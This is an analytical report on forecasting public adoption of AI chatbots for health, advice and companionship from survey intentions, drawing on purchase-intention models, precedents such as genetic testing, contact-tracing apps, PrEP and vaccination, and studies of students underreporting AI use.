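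In the invented poll, where the intention share is 20%, adoption could be from 10% to 60%. The 12.7% from conversion weights and the 21% from the Juster scale are both inside this range, so the bounds cannot show which forecast is better. The range is always 50 points wide, however many people answer the poll. If only 2% of people say they will use an AI companion, the range runs from 1% to 51%, so half of people could still adopt one.

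The share of people who say they will do something can differ widely from the share who do it, even when nobody has lied, changed their mind or misjudged their own future. If everyone in a population has a 51% chance of doing something, everyone's best yes-or-no answer is yes, but about half will not do it. Asking people for the chance itself would have produced the correct forecast of 51%, and under Manski's assumptions the average of such answers is always the correct forecast.

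Manski tested the bounds on a survey of the US high school class of 1972, which asked in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Roughly 10,000 men and 10,000 women answered. Of the men, 43% expected to be taking academic courses and 33% were, well within the bounds of 22% to 72%. But 17% expected to be taking vocational or technical courses and only 5% were, below the lower bound of 9%. Of the men who had expected to take vocational or technical courses, only 16% were taking them, while Manski's assumptions implied at least half would be.

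A fertility survey also gave mixed results. In 1970 researchers asked American women whether they intended to have more children, and in 1975 they asked what had happened. Of those who intended to, 66% had another child, compared with 12% of those who didn't intend to, which fits the bounds. But only 41% of the women who intended to have their next child within two years did so. The women in the survey were better at predicting whether they would have a child than when, and a forecast of next year's AI use based on general willingness to use it could have the same problem.

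The bounds also change if people say yes at a different probability threshold. Juster (1964), in *Anticipations and Purchases*, pointed out that "plan" is vague enough for some people to say they plan to buy a car when the chance is only about 25%. If everyone used a 25% threshold, an intention share of 20% would imply adoption of between 5% and 40%. People probably use an even lower threshold when asked whether they "would consider" using AI. If the forecaster thinks the threshold is somewhere between 25% and 50%, the range widens to between 5% and 60%.

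Manski also distinguished asking people to predict their choice ("For whom do you expect to vote?") from asking what they would choose given what they know now ("For whom would you vote if the election were held today?"). The answers can differ because someone might favour a candidate today but expect to learn something that would change their mind. Asking whether people would want a chatbot's help if they were depressed is closer to the second. To forecast from the answers, researchers have to know what people will learn before the real choice and how they will respond to it.

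The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that no event will affect everyone at once. When one respondent loses a job and another gets a raise, the effects on a forecast tend to cancel out. When a company makes its best medical chatbot free, most respondents become more likely to use it. Adoption could then exceed the upper bound even if their stated chances were reasonable on the day of the poll.

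### Modelling mistakes and changes of mind

Manski's range is wide because he assumed very little about the respondents. Marketing researchers have obtained narrower forecasts by assuming more. In 1979 Donald Morrison proposed a three-part model. First, each person has a true chance of buying, which the survey measures with random error. Second, some people's true chances change before they decide. Third, the average estimate may be too high or too low, for instance because the economy changes or respondents tend to give favourable answers.

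Morrison assumed that true chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and that each answer is a noisy reading of the person's true chance. The best estimate of someone's true chance is then a weighted average of their answer and the population average. If the person later changes their mind, the model replaces their true chance with a random draw from the same population. This gives a straight-line formula:

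chance of buying = (1 − c) × [w × answer + (1 − w) × average] + c × average − bias

Here w is the reliability of the answers and c is the probability that a person's true chance changes. Suppose the average is 20%, w is 0.6, c is 0.25 and the bias is five percentage points. Someone who puts their chance at 80% has an estimated true chance of 56%. Allowing for changes of mind brings this down to 47%, and subtracting the bias brings it to 42%. The same steps give a forecast of 6% for someone who answers zero.

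Random error and changes of mind pull both people towards the average, but only the bias changes the average itself, lowering it from 20% to 15%. It would therefore be a mistake to halve the whole forecast because only 42% of the "80%" group adopted.

*On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* tested Morrison's model partly by asking people to rate the same product ideas twice. Their answers were about as consistent as the model's assumptions implied. But Morrison's formula is linear, so if AI use has a threshold, as purchases of packaged goods did, the formula will give the wrong probabilities for people on at least one side of that threshold.

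Morrison designed his model to describe how intentions relate to purchases, and estimating its bias requires purchase data. Armstrong and colleagues used it to forecast by subtracting the previous round's bias from the new average intention. This works if the bias is stable, but it can give a negative forecast when few people intend to buy. If average intention was 8% last time and 3% of people bought, the bias was five percentage points, and a new average of 4% gives a forecast of −1%. Armstrong's team got some negative forecasts from the Conference Board's data and set them to zero.

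In Morrison's model everyone is equally likely to change their mind. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures*, developed a model that allows people who intend to buy and people who don't to change at different rates. In the form that Armstrong's team used, the share of buyers is:

average true intention × [1 + (c₀ − c₁) × d × share without a true intention]

c₀ is the rate at which people who don't intend to buy change their minds, c₁ is the rate for people who do, and d measures how widely people's true chances of buying vary. Sales exceed the average intention if people who don't intend to buy are more likely to change their minds than people who do, and fall short if the reverse is true.

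When the average true intention is 20% and d is 0.4, the forecast is 21.3% if 30% of people without an intention change their minds and 10% of those with one do. If each rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, the forecast ranges from 13.6% to 26.4%. This range is far narrower than Manski's 10% to 60% because it rests on the assumptions of a particular distribution of chances and no overall bias. Bemmaor used intentions data to derive bounds on the share of people who buy, and showed that the bounds were consistent with the actual shares in several data sets.

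Armstrong and colleagues compared how the methods performed when each could use data from an earlier round of purchases. The figures are errors relative to a forecast of no change, so lower is better.

| Method | French cars, 14 months | US cars 1987–89, 6 months | US wireless, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for each answer | .92 | .91 | .59 |
| Two weights | .79 | .91 | .63 |
| Average intention minus past bias (Morrison) | .97 | .55 | .66 |
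| Different rates of change (Bemmaor) | .73 | .48 | .57 |

The method based on Bemmaor's model was best in all three comparisons and best or tied in the other four. The team had not expected this. For wireless, the product most like AI, simple weights for each answer did almost as well.

### Adding facts about the respondent

Weights and averages do not distinguish between people who give the same answer. Sun and Morwitz built a joint model, which estimates intention and purchase together from circumstances such as income, occupation and family size. It allows for exaggerated answers, changes in circumstances after the survey and an imperfect link between intention and purchase. They fitted it to one group of households and used it to predict what another group would buy within a year. The table compares the predicted and actual numbers of buyers.

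| Households' answer | Bought | Morrison | Bemmaor | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: intended to buy (95) | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
| Car: did not (905) | 9 | 114 | 43 | 11 |
| Computer: within 6 months (82) | 59 | 50 | 52 | 62 |
| Computer: in 7–12 months (168) | 64 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| Computer: not within a year (855) | 13 | 29 | 45 | 15 |

The gain was large for cars. There were 51 buyers in total, and the joint model predicted 54, Bemmaor's model 95 and Morrison's 152. Nearly all of the older models' overestimate came from people who had said they would not buy.

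For computers, the joint model came closest to the actual number of buyers in each of the three groups, but its total of 142 was further from the true 136 than Morrison's 138. Morrison's model predicted too few buyers among people who intended to buy and too many among the rest, and these errors nearly cancelled out in its total.

Sun and Morwitz also tried the model without past purchase data. They assumed that circumstances affect intentions and purchases in the same way, and that the correlation between intentions and purchases was .53, the average from the meta-analysis by Sheppard and colleagues. Its forecasts were less accurate than with past data but more accurate than the older models' forecasts. However, they had tried several correlations and reported .53 because it predicted best, which they could know only after the purchases happened.

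The version of the model that Sun and Morwitz tested assumes that people only exaggerate their intentions. That assumption suits computers in the 1980s, which they describe as a socially desirable product. They estimated a 13% chance that someone with no real intention of buying a computer within a year would say they meant to buy one in seven to 12 months. People may instead understate their interest in an AI companion, and a model that corrects only for exaggeration would then make the forecast less accurate.

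### Awareness, availability and time

A survey about a new product usually describes it first, so every respondent has heard of it. Outside the survey, many people never hear of the product or can't get it. Forecasters therefore often multiply expected adoption by the share of people who will know about the product and the share who will be able to get it. Jamieson and Bass (1989) studied how to adjust stated intentions to predict how many people would try a new product for the first time.

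If the invented poll's 12.7% applied only to people who knew about a chatbot and could get it, and 60% knew about it and 80% of those could get it, the forecast would fall to 6.1%. This assumes that people who hear about the product are no more interested in it than those who don't. But people looking for emotional support are more likely to notice an app that offers it, so multiplying the shares may cut the forecast too far.

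Forecasters can also easily make the same adjustment twice. A conversion rate from a real product launch already reflects people who said they would buy but never saw the product in a shop, so multiplying it by awareness would count them twice. Adjusting for awareness and access now removes few people from a forecast for general chatbots in the United States, but it still matters for a specialised service that requires a subscription, a referral or a minimum age.

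Even a correct forecast of how many people will eventually adopt a product doesn't show when they will start using it. Frank Bass, who co-wrote the 1989 paper, had proposed what became the standard model of how new products spread. In each period, some of the remaining eventual adopters start on their own, and others start because people around them already have. Suppose 30% of adults will eventually adopt a product. Each year, 3% of the eventual adopters who haven't started do so on their own. The share of them who start because others have is 0.4 times the proportion of eventual adopters already using the product. Adoption would then be 0.9% of adults after one year, 3.7% after three and 8.5% after five.

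An intentions question with no time limit may help a forecaster estimate the 30%, but it helps little with the speed of adoption. A question about the next year leaves the market's eventual size unclear, since a low answer could mean either a small market or a large one that is slow to start. Earlier data on how use has grown can help distinguish the two. For a new use of a chatbot that people already have, the early stage of growth may pass much faster, because nobody needs to buy or install anything.

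### When the product changes after the poll

Forecasters have mostly estimated conversion rates for products such as cars, appliances and telephone services, which changed little between the survey and the purchase. Within months, an AI product can improve, become free or appear inside an app people already use. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a computer maker that cuts prices by 30% after a survey. The cut can't have affected people's answers, but it probably raises demand a good deal. Their model has a term for such changes, but to use it a forecaster must know how much the product will change and how strongly people will respond.

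If a chatbot becomes free and much better, most of the extra adoption is likely to come from people who said they would not adopt, because many enthusiasts were going to adopt anyway. Suppose that, in the invented poll, this change raises the conversion rate for "probably will not" from 6% to 20% and for "definitely will not" from 2% to 10%. The forecast rises from 12.7% to 19.0%, although nobody's answer has changed. A scandal or a new legal restriction could lower the rates just as quickly.

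Building AI into existing apps makes the old rates still less reliable. People buy cars deliberately, but someone who says they will definitely not use AI for health may search for a symptom and read the AI summary at the top of the results. If the forecast counts that as use, that person has adopted AI without changing their habits.

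## What happened with earlier sensitive products and health services?

Products and services that people found frightening, private or embarrassing are closer precedents for AI companions than cars and computers, whose conversion rates may be a poor guide. Five have usable figures for both intentions and later use: a genetic test for Huntington's disease, contact-tracing apps, HIV prevention pills, COVID-19 vaccination and video appointments with doctors. Dividing the share of people who later used each one by the share who said they would gives a ratio that is below 1 if people overstated what they would do and above 1 if they understated it.

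### A genetic test that most people said they wanted

Huntington's disease is an inherited, fatal brain disease with no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and symptoms begin at an average age of about 40. Since the late 1980s, healthy people at risk have been able to take a test that predicts whether they will develop it.

Surveys done before there was a predictive test for Huntington's disease found that 57% to 84% of people at risk were interested in it, according to *Paradox of a better test for Huntington's disease* (Maat-Kievit, Vegter-van der Vlis and colleagues). Early studies found that only 2% to 16% took it. In the Netherlands, 24% took it between 1987 and 1997. In the UK, an estimated 17.4% took it between 1994 and 2014, according to *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016).

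Most of the shortfall came before anyone reached a clinic. About a third of the people on the Dutch register of those at risk applied for the test, and 73% of applicants took it. *Prospective Evaluation of Predictive DNA Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Ibisler, Ocklenburg and colleagues, 2017), a small German study, found a similar rate among people who had come for counselling. It recorded the initial wishes of 69 people. Of the 53 who wanted the test, 39 (74%) took it. Three of the 12 who were undecided also took it, but none of the four who didn't want it did. Someone who has booked an appointment is therefore much more likely to take the test than someone who has expressed interest in a survey.

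Fear of the result seems to have mattered more than inconvenience. Maat-Kievit and colleagues report that people declined mainly because they feared being unable to cope with bad news. Physician's Weekly reported on a later American study of people who had chosen not to take the test, in which 66% cited the lack of an effective treatment and 66% cited being unable to unlearn the result. Fewer cited the burden of the testing process (41%) or its length (39%).

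In 1993 researchers identified the mutation itself, which made testing simpler, more reliable and available to everyone at risk. The Dutch team had expected more people to come forward, but the number of applicants fell after an initial rise. In the UK, the number of tests fell from an average of 535 a year in 1994–98 to 362 a year in 1999–2014, so delay alone does not explain why fewer people took the test than had said they would.

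Uptake depends on how researchers count the people at risk. Baig's group had earlier reported 18% after only four years of testing, using a lower estimate of how common the disease was and leaving out people who became at risk during the study. A Slovenian figure of 44.7% covers only people researchers had identified from registries and medical records. Even that figure is below the lowest share of people who had expressed interest in testing.

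People are more willing to take a test if they can act on the result. *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma* reports that 126 of 128 people in Norway accepted a test for a gene that raises the risk of melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors can catch early. These people had contacted the clinic themselves, so their 98% uptake should be compared with the 73% of Dutch applicants who took the Huntington's test rather than the 17.4% of everyone at risk in the UK.

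### Contact-tracing apps

In spring 2020 several governments planned phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US on whether they would install one. Overall, 74.8% said they probably or definitely would, and that share was at least 68% in each country.

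In its first three weeks, France's contact-tracing app had 1.9 million downloads, equal to about 3% of the population, and 460,000 people uninstalled it, according to figures in *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*. Adoption was much higher in Britain, where 49% of the 1,001 respondents in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* had the app on their phones. The French count came soon after launch, and the British figure is self-reported, so the true difference may be smaller. But *The Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App* (Hengst, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) notes that uptake across Europe ranged from 1% to 50% of the population. Stated intentions varied too little between countries to have predicted that range.

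One reason for the difference may be that the British app had an everyday use. Two-thirds of its users had checked in at a venue with it, at a time when pubs and restaurants had to collect visitors' details. Checking in gave people a reason to install the app at a particular moment, which a general wish to slow the epidemic did not.

The survey's design probably raised the share of people who said they would install the app. Altmann and colleagues described the app and its benefits at some length before asking about it, and about 40% of those who agreed to take part never reached the main questionnaire, which required passing a comprehension check. People with little interest in the app may have been more likely to drop out. Another French survey, *Early Acceptability of a Mobile App for Contact Tracing*, classed only 19% of its 1,003 respondents as supporting such an app and half as reluctant.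 *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Blom, Wenz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a probability sample in Germany in the week the country's app came out. It estimated that 81% of adults aged 18 to 77 were able to install the app, but only 35% were both able and willing.

Australia has the closest match between the app described in the survey and the one released. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, surveyed two samples in April 2020, shortly before the government launched its COVIDSafe app, and two more in May and June. Before the launch, 62% to 70% found the tracking schemes acceptable. For the government app, this meant they said they would download and use it. After the launch, 44% said they had downloaded it and another 14% said they intended to. Uptake was no higher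 in June than in May, so few of those who still intended to download it seem to have done so.

Even the 44% was probably too high. COVIDSafe had 6.5 million downloads by early July, or roughly one for every three Australian adults. University graduates were overrepresented in the samples, and some respondents may have claimed to have the app because the government had told them that downloading it was a civic duty. Until late June, the app worked on iPhones only if the phone was unlocked with the app open on the screen. Garrett and colleagues estimated that the app was working properly for only about 61% of users.

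### HIV prevention pills

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medication that people without HIV take to avoid infection. People who ask for it have to tell a doctor about their sex life, and in many places men who have sex with men risk discrimination if others find out.

*Significant insights from a National survey in China* covers 1,151 male students who have sex with men. About 59% knew of PrEP and were willing to use it, but only 8% were willing and had taken it. Fewer than half of those who had taken it took it as prescribed, which is under 4% of the sample. The students were surveyed only once, in late 2021, so some of those who were willing may have started later.

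Offering the pills directly to people closed much of this gap. *How I Wish This Thing Was Initiated 100 Years Ago!* reports that 83% of 55 HIV-negative men in an earlier Kenyan sample were willing to take a daily pill. *PrEP uptake and adherence in relation to HIV-1 incidence* reports that when researchers offered PrEP to 170 eligible men in the Kenyan town of Kilifi, 66% accepted at the first offer and another 19 men at later visits. By the end of the study, only 64 reported taking it. That is 58% of the men still in contact with the researchers, or 38% of those eligible if everyone who had lost contact had stopped.

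A PrEP survey's result can also depend heavily on the price it mentions. *Willingness to Use and Adhere to HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* found that 84.9% of 524 men in Chengdu were willing to use PrEP within six months if it was effective and free. *Prevalence of actual uptake and willingness to use pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2018) found that only 7.7% of respondents in Hong Kong were willing to use it if they had to buy it from a private clinic. The cities and questions differ in other ways too, but a forecast based on the Chengdu figure would probably be far too high for a product that people had to pay for.

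### Vaccination among people who said no

With COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, many people who had not intended to get vaccinated later did. Three studies recorded people's intentions and followed up with the same people. *Longitudinal assessment of COVID-19 vaccine uptake* surveyed an American panel in April 2021 and again in February 2022. *Changing Attitudes toward the COVID-19 Vaccine among North Carolina Participants* tracked nearly 19,000 volunteers from around the new year until mid-May 2021. *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior* followed 918 people in Poland, starting before the vaccine was available. The table gives the share of each group that got vaccinated.

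| Study | Willing | Unsure or waiting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US panel | 96% | 57% | 28% |
| North Carolina | 99% | 80% | 53% |
| Poland | at least 92% | 52% | 21% |

In Poland, 44% said they would get vaccinated and at least 62% did. More than a third of those who got vaccinated had been undecided or opposed.

The middle group in the US panel wanted to wait until there was more experience with the vaccine. Most of them did wait, and then got vaccinated after seeing many others do so. Forecasters would have misread this group's answers only if they had counted "wait and see" as "no".

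During the follow-up periods, many employers, universities and governments also began to require vaccination for work, study or travel. The vaccine was free and, after the first months of shortage, easy to get. None of the three studies separates the effects of rules, convenience and reassurance, so the rates at which refusers later got vaccinated may not apply to a product that nobody requires.

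The timing of the follow-up matters too. *Trajectory of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Over Time*, an American study from 2021, found that only 54% of people who had said they were willing to be vaccinated had received a dose by the follow-up, when not everyone was eligible yet. A forecaster who checked then would have concluded that people had overstated their intentions.

The share of reluctant people who later got vaccinated also varied between groups. *Characterising reasons for reversals of COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy among Japanese people* cites a study of American patients who had recovered from severe COVID-19, in which 38% of refusers but only 15% of the undecided got vaccinated within a year. Undecided people are therefore not always more likely to get vaccinated than those who refuse.

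### Video appointments with doctors

Fischer, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Telehealth Utilization in the United States*, found that before the pandemic about 4% of 2,555 American adults had seen a doctor by video, while 49% were interested in doing so in future. *Assessment of Patient Preferences for Telehealth in Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Health Care* reported a later survey in which 45% of 2,080 adults had had at least one video visit since March 2020.

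Telehealth is a well-known example of unexpectedly fast adoption, but the 49% survey figure slightly overestimated eventual use. A reader would have gone wrong only by treating it as a forecast for the next normal year, or by dismissing it because few people had yet used video visits. Interest was already widespread before the pandemic. Use rose when many clinics stopped routine in-person visits, began offering video ones and could more easily get insurers to pay for them.

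People also used video visits without preferring them. *Telemedicine Use and Health-Related Concerns of Patients With Chronic Conditions During COVID-19* surveyed 2,210 members of online health communities, most of whom had chronic conditions. Before the pandemic, 9% had used telehealth, and 49% had a virtual visit in a four-month period during it. Yet 43% wanted to return to face-to-face appointments, and 27% wanted to keep using telehealth afterwards. Asking people which kind of appointment they preferred would have badly underestimated their use of video.

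### Comparing the cases

| Case | Intention share | Later uptake | Time between | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's test, UK | 57–84% | 17% | over 20 years | 0.2–0.3 |
| Huntington's test, Netherlands | 57–84% | 24% | over 10 years | 0.3–0.4 |
| Tracing app, France | at least 68% | about 3% | about 3 months | about 0.04 |
| Tracing app, Australia | 62–70% | 44% | 3–11 weeks | 0.6–0.7 |
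| PrEP, Chinese students | 59% | 8% | none (one survey) | 0.1 |
| PrEP, Kenya, first offer | 83% | 66% | separate studies | 0.8 |
| Video visits, US | 49% | 45% | before and after March 2020 | 0.9 |
| Vaccine, North Carolina | 76% | 88–94% | 4–5 months | 1.2 |
| Vaccine, Poland | 44% | at least 62% | before and after release | 1.4 |

Averaging these ratios would not give a usable correction for a new poll. Only the vaccine studies followed the same people over time. The Chinese PrEP figures come from a single survey, and the remaining rows compare different samples. The early interest in the Huntington's test may not have come from the UK or the Netherlands. "Interested", "willing" and "will install" also mean different things. Three of the five cases come from the same pandemic, when rules and habits changed unusually fast.

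The set probably also exaggerates the typical error. Researchers are more likely to write about a test that hardly anyone took, or about refusers who changed their minds, than about a service that 30% of people said they would use and 29% did. The ratios are therefore examples of how large the errors can be, and can't be used to estimate how often errors that large occur.

### What determines the direction of the error

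Juster's formula for adoption, x = pr + (1 − p)s, helps explain why the cases differ. Subtracting the intention share, p, from both sides gives:

adoption − intention share = (1 − p)s − p(1 − r)

The first term is the share of the population who adopt without having intended to, and the second is the share who intend to adopt but don't. For the Huntington's test, almost all the error came from people who intended to take it and didn't. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a plan for research on another genetic test, notes that nobody took the Huntington's test without having intended to. With vaccination, nearly everyone who intended to get vaccinated did, and the error came from people who got vaccinated without having intended to.

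People who intend to adopt a product or service are more likely to drop out when they have to take several steps, pay, face a frightening result that won't change, or keep going for months. People are more likely to adopt something they hadn't intended to use when it stays available, others' experience reassures them, the usual alternative is no longer available, or someone requires them to use it. Availability alone isn't enough, since the Huntington's test was offered for decades without having that effect.

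Low intention shares are also more likely to be underestimates, because most people said no and could still adopt. If 5% of respondents say they intend to adopt, actual adoption will exceed 5% when 5.3% of the others adopt, even if none of those who said yes do.

### Testing AI uses against these features

Chatbots are often free, and people can use them in private and without an appointment. This removes most of the practical obstacles that willing people faced in getting PrEP. It also makes unplanned use easy, because someone can type in a worry within a minute of having it.

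Tracing apps were free, took a few minutes to install and required no appointment, yet people overstated their intentions to use them. This suggests that these features alone don't make stated intentions reliable. Tracing apps also differed from chatbots in two ways that probably mattered. Many people saw them as a form of government surveillance, and most users got nothing back on an ordinary day, whereas a chatbot answers a question the user already has.

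Medical questions best fit the pattern in which surveys understate adoption. People have symptoms repeatedly, and those who struggle to get an appointment could turn to a chatbot even if they would rather see a doctor, as happened with video visits. The Huntington's case suggests an exception when people dread the answer. A chatbot's reply is less final than a genetic test, but someone who fears that a lump is cancer may still prefer not to ask. Polls could therefore underestimate how many people ask about a rash and overestimate how many ask about the symptoms that worry them most.

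People face even fewer obstacles to using AI for personal advice. Someone already using a chatbot to draft an email to a difficult colleague can ask in the next message what to do about the colleague, without having decided to use AI for advice. Few people would say in a survey that they plan to do this, so the share who state an intention is likely to be lower than the share who end up asking for advice.

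Emotional support from a chatbot has the same advantages, and people often need it at night or while waiting for a therapist. Telling a survey that you would turn to a chatbot is also less flattering than promising to install an app to protect others, so stigma should lower the share of people who say they would use one. Here too, surveys probably understate how many people will try a chatbot once. The direction of the error is less certain for regular use, since many of the Kenyan men who accepted PrEP later stopped taking it.

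The difference between trying a product and continuing to use it matters most for companionship, which depends on repeated use. A specialised companion app may require an account, a subscription or proof of age, each of which will put off some people who meant to use it. Polls could therefore underestimate how many people ever try an AI companion but overestimate how many use one every month. The five cases offer the least guidance on companionship, because none involved a product that makes its users look lonely.

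## Does stigma make people hide AI use, and can surveys correct for it?

Social desirability bias can distort a forecast of AI use in two ways. Current users may deny that they use AI, which makes current use look too low. People who expect to start may say that they won't, which lowers the share who report an intention to start. Suppose 20% of adults already use a chatbot for emotional support and another 10% will start within a year. If a quarter of each group hides its use or plans, a poll will find 15% using one and 7.5% planning to. A forecaster who adds the two will predict 22.5% instead of 30%.

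A change in stigma can also look like a change in use. If use stays at 20% but the share of users who deny it falls from 25% to 10%, reported use rises from 15% to 18%.

### Why people shade their answers

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on social desirability bias and distinguishes three motives for hiding the truth. People may fear material consequences, such as punishment or losing a job, they may worry about what others will think of them, or they may not want to admit something to themselves. A promise of anonymity won't help with the third motive. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as sociable may not want to tick a box that says they talk to a chatbot for company.

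Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that sensitivity bias arises only when four conditions all hold. The respondent must have someone in mind, such as an interviewer, a spouse, an employer or themselves. They must also believe that this person could learn or guess their answer, that the person would prefer a particular answer, and that giving a different one would lead to some harm, such as embarrassment or a fine. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash have no reason to fear anyone's reaction, but a husband who fills in a survey about AI companions with his wife beside him may meet all four conditions.

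The same reasoning explains why the bias sometimes reverses. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a workplace that encourages AI. An employee who avoids it, perhaps over its environmental impact or because they don't know how to use it, has a reason to overstate their use. Some Australians may have falsely claimed to have the COVIDSafe app for a similar reason.

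Under-reporting and over-reporting can occur in the same survey. If 50 of 1,000 workers hide their AI use from a sceptical manager and 50 others, hoping to please a keen manager, falsely report using it, the company's total will be right, but the survey will understate use in the first manager's department and overstate it in the second's.

### Sixty per cent of students, ninety per cent of their peers

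Estimates of AI use differed by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting, and nearly all of them relied on self-reports. In *Underreporting of AI use*, the best-known study of hidden AI use, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tested whether social desirability bias could explain these differences. They presented the results at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers.

Researchers used indirect questioning, which means asking people about their peers as well as themselves. The idea is that someone who is ashamed of using AI will still say that their friends use it. In the winter of 2024–25, the researchers anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about whether they used AI, which systems they used and on how many days a week, and then about how much their peers used it.

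About 60% of students said they used AI, but they said about 90% of their peers did. When asked how often, the median answer for a peer was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for themselves was zero or one.

The researchers then showed the 60% and 90% figures to a separate group, which The Hechinger Report describes as 98 undergraduates surveyed online, and asked what could explain the difference. Respondents said admitting to AI use was like admitting you were lazy or couldn't complete coursework on your own. One thought students feared getting caught and possibly expelled. Ling, Kale and Imas analysed these free-text explanations and answers to direct questions, and concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap.

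Imas told Chicago Booth Review that true use was probably close to 90%, but acknowledged that the team had no record of what students actually did. He based the estimate partly on seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walked to the back of his own classroom.

### Do students overestimate their peers?

The 30-point gap would measure underreporting only if students knew how many of their peers used AI, and they may not. Students notice a classmate with ChatGPT open but have no reason to notice one who is working without it. One respondent in the follow-up survey said that a small group who relied on AI for coursework led others to assume that most students did. Imas's classroom observations have the same problem.

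Students also often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex, as The Hechinger Report notes. The gap between what students report about themselves and about their peers in those surveys is partly a misperception of peers, so researchers who treated the peer figure as the true rate would have overstated the behaviour.

The two questions also may not have measured the same thing. The University of Chicago's account of the study treats 60% and 90% as estimates of the same number, but according to The Hechinger Report, the 90% were students who believed that the average student on campus used AI. Imas said the question was about a "representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and every well-informed respondent should say so. The peer figure could then reach 100% without anybody lying or misjudging their classmates. Asking what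 percentage of students use AI would have avoided this problem.

The frequency answers are harder to explain this way, because accurate answers about a typical peer should have roughly the same median as accurate answers about oneself. However, the comparison is between a median and a most common answer, which can differ even within one set of answers. For example, if 40% of students used AI on zero or one day a week and the rest were spread evenly from two days to seven, the most common answer would be zero or one, but the median would be between two and three.

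The follow-up survey shows that students find shame a believable explanation. But its 98 respondents were guessing about other people, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the original 338 answered falsely.

Direct questions elsewhere have produced much higher figures. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, in the same winter. Asked about themselves, 82.5% said they used generative AI for academic purposes. Students there may have used AI more or felt less ashamed of it, and the researchers had advertised the survey as one about technology in general.

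The answer options may also have affected the results. The Middlebury survey offered several levels of use, and 23.5% of students chose "rarely", meaning a few times a semester. Only 59% used AI at least a few times a month. If occasional users at Chicago answered no when asked simply whether they used AI, the two colleges could have had similar levels of use without anyone lying.

Some students hide their AI use from classmates and professors. In *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities. Students described closing tabs, dimming their screens and switching windows when a professor walked past. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who openly used AI themselves. Many felt ashamed but kept using AI, which suggests that shame can reduce reported use more than actual use. But all 19 described their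 use to an interviewer, so people who hide AI use from classmates won't necessarily hide it from researchers.

Imas expected the shame to fade within a few years. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found that in spring 2026, 84% of students at one university reported using generative AI at least weekly. This direct question set a stricter threshold than "do you use it", and the result was close to the figure Chicago students had given for their peers. Greater use, greater candour or a different university could each explain the increase.

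### Hiding one answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without researchers knowing which of them did. Respondents are randomly split into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I have used a chatbot as a romantic partner". Because the groups are alike on average, any difference between their average counts should come from the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.12 and 2.30, the difference of 0.18 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 18% of people.

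This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The margin of error is therefore about 12 points, and the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. If 12% of people admit to the behaviour when asked directly, that figure is within the range, so the list experiment hasn't shown that anyone lied.

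Blair and colleagues calculate that an estimate from a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of one from a direct question, so researchers would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, they would have an 80% chance of detecting bias only if it exceeded 16 points. A double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears on one of them, roughly halves the variance.

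A list can also expose people if every statement on it is true of them, because reporting the maximum gives away the sensitive answer. Researchers therefore usually include at least one statement that most people will reject.

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports an early list experiment on AI, conducted in May 2023 with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. All the students saw four harmless statements, about, for example, having received a top mark in a subject or intending to take summer courses. One group also saw a statement about having used ChatGPT to cheat on assignments or tests, and another saw one about intending to do so. The control group saw only the four harmless statements, then answered direct questions about both past and intended cheating with ChatGPT.

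The list experiment implied that 23.7% had cheated, while only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. The 14-point difference was statistically significant, but its margin of error was also about 14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. Estimates for smaller groups were even less reliable, and the reported results imply an impossible cheating rate of about −10% among newly enrolled women.

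These students had good reasons to deny cheating. The schools that distributed the survey regularly reminded them of the penalties, which included expulsion for repeat offenders. Students are also more likely to deny having "cheated" than to deny having used AI.

When asked directly, 22.5% of students said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, close to the list experiment's estimate of 21.6%. Students seem to have hidden past cheating but not their intention to cheat, perhaps because a school can't punish an intention. The margin of error was again about 14 points, so students may still have substantially understated their intention to cheat.

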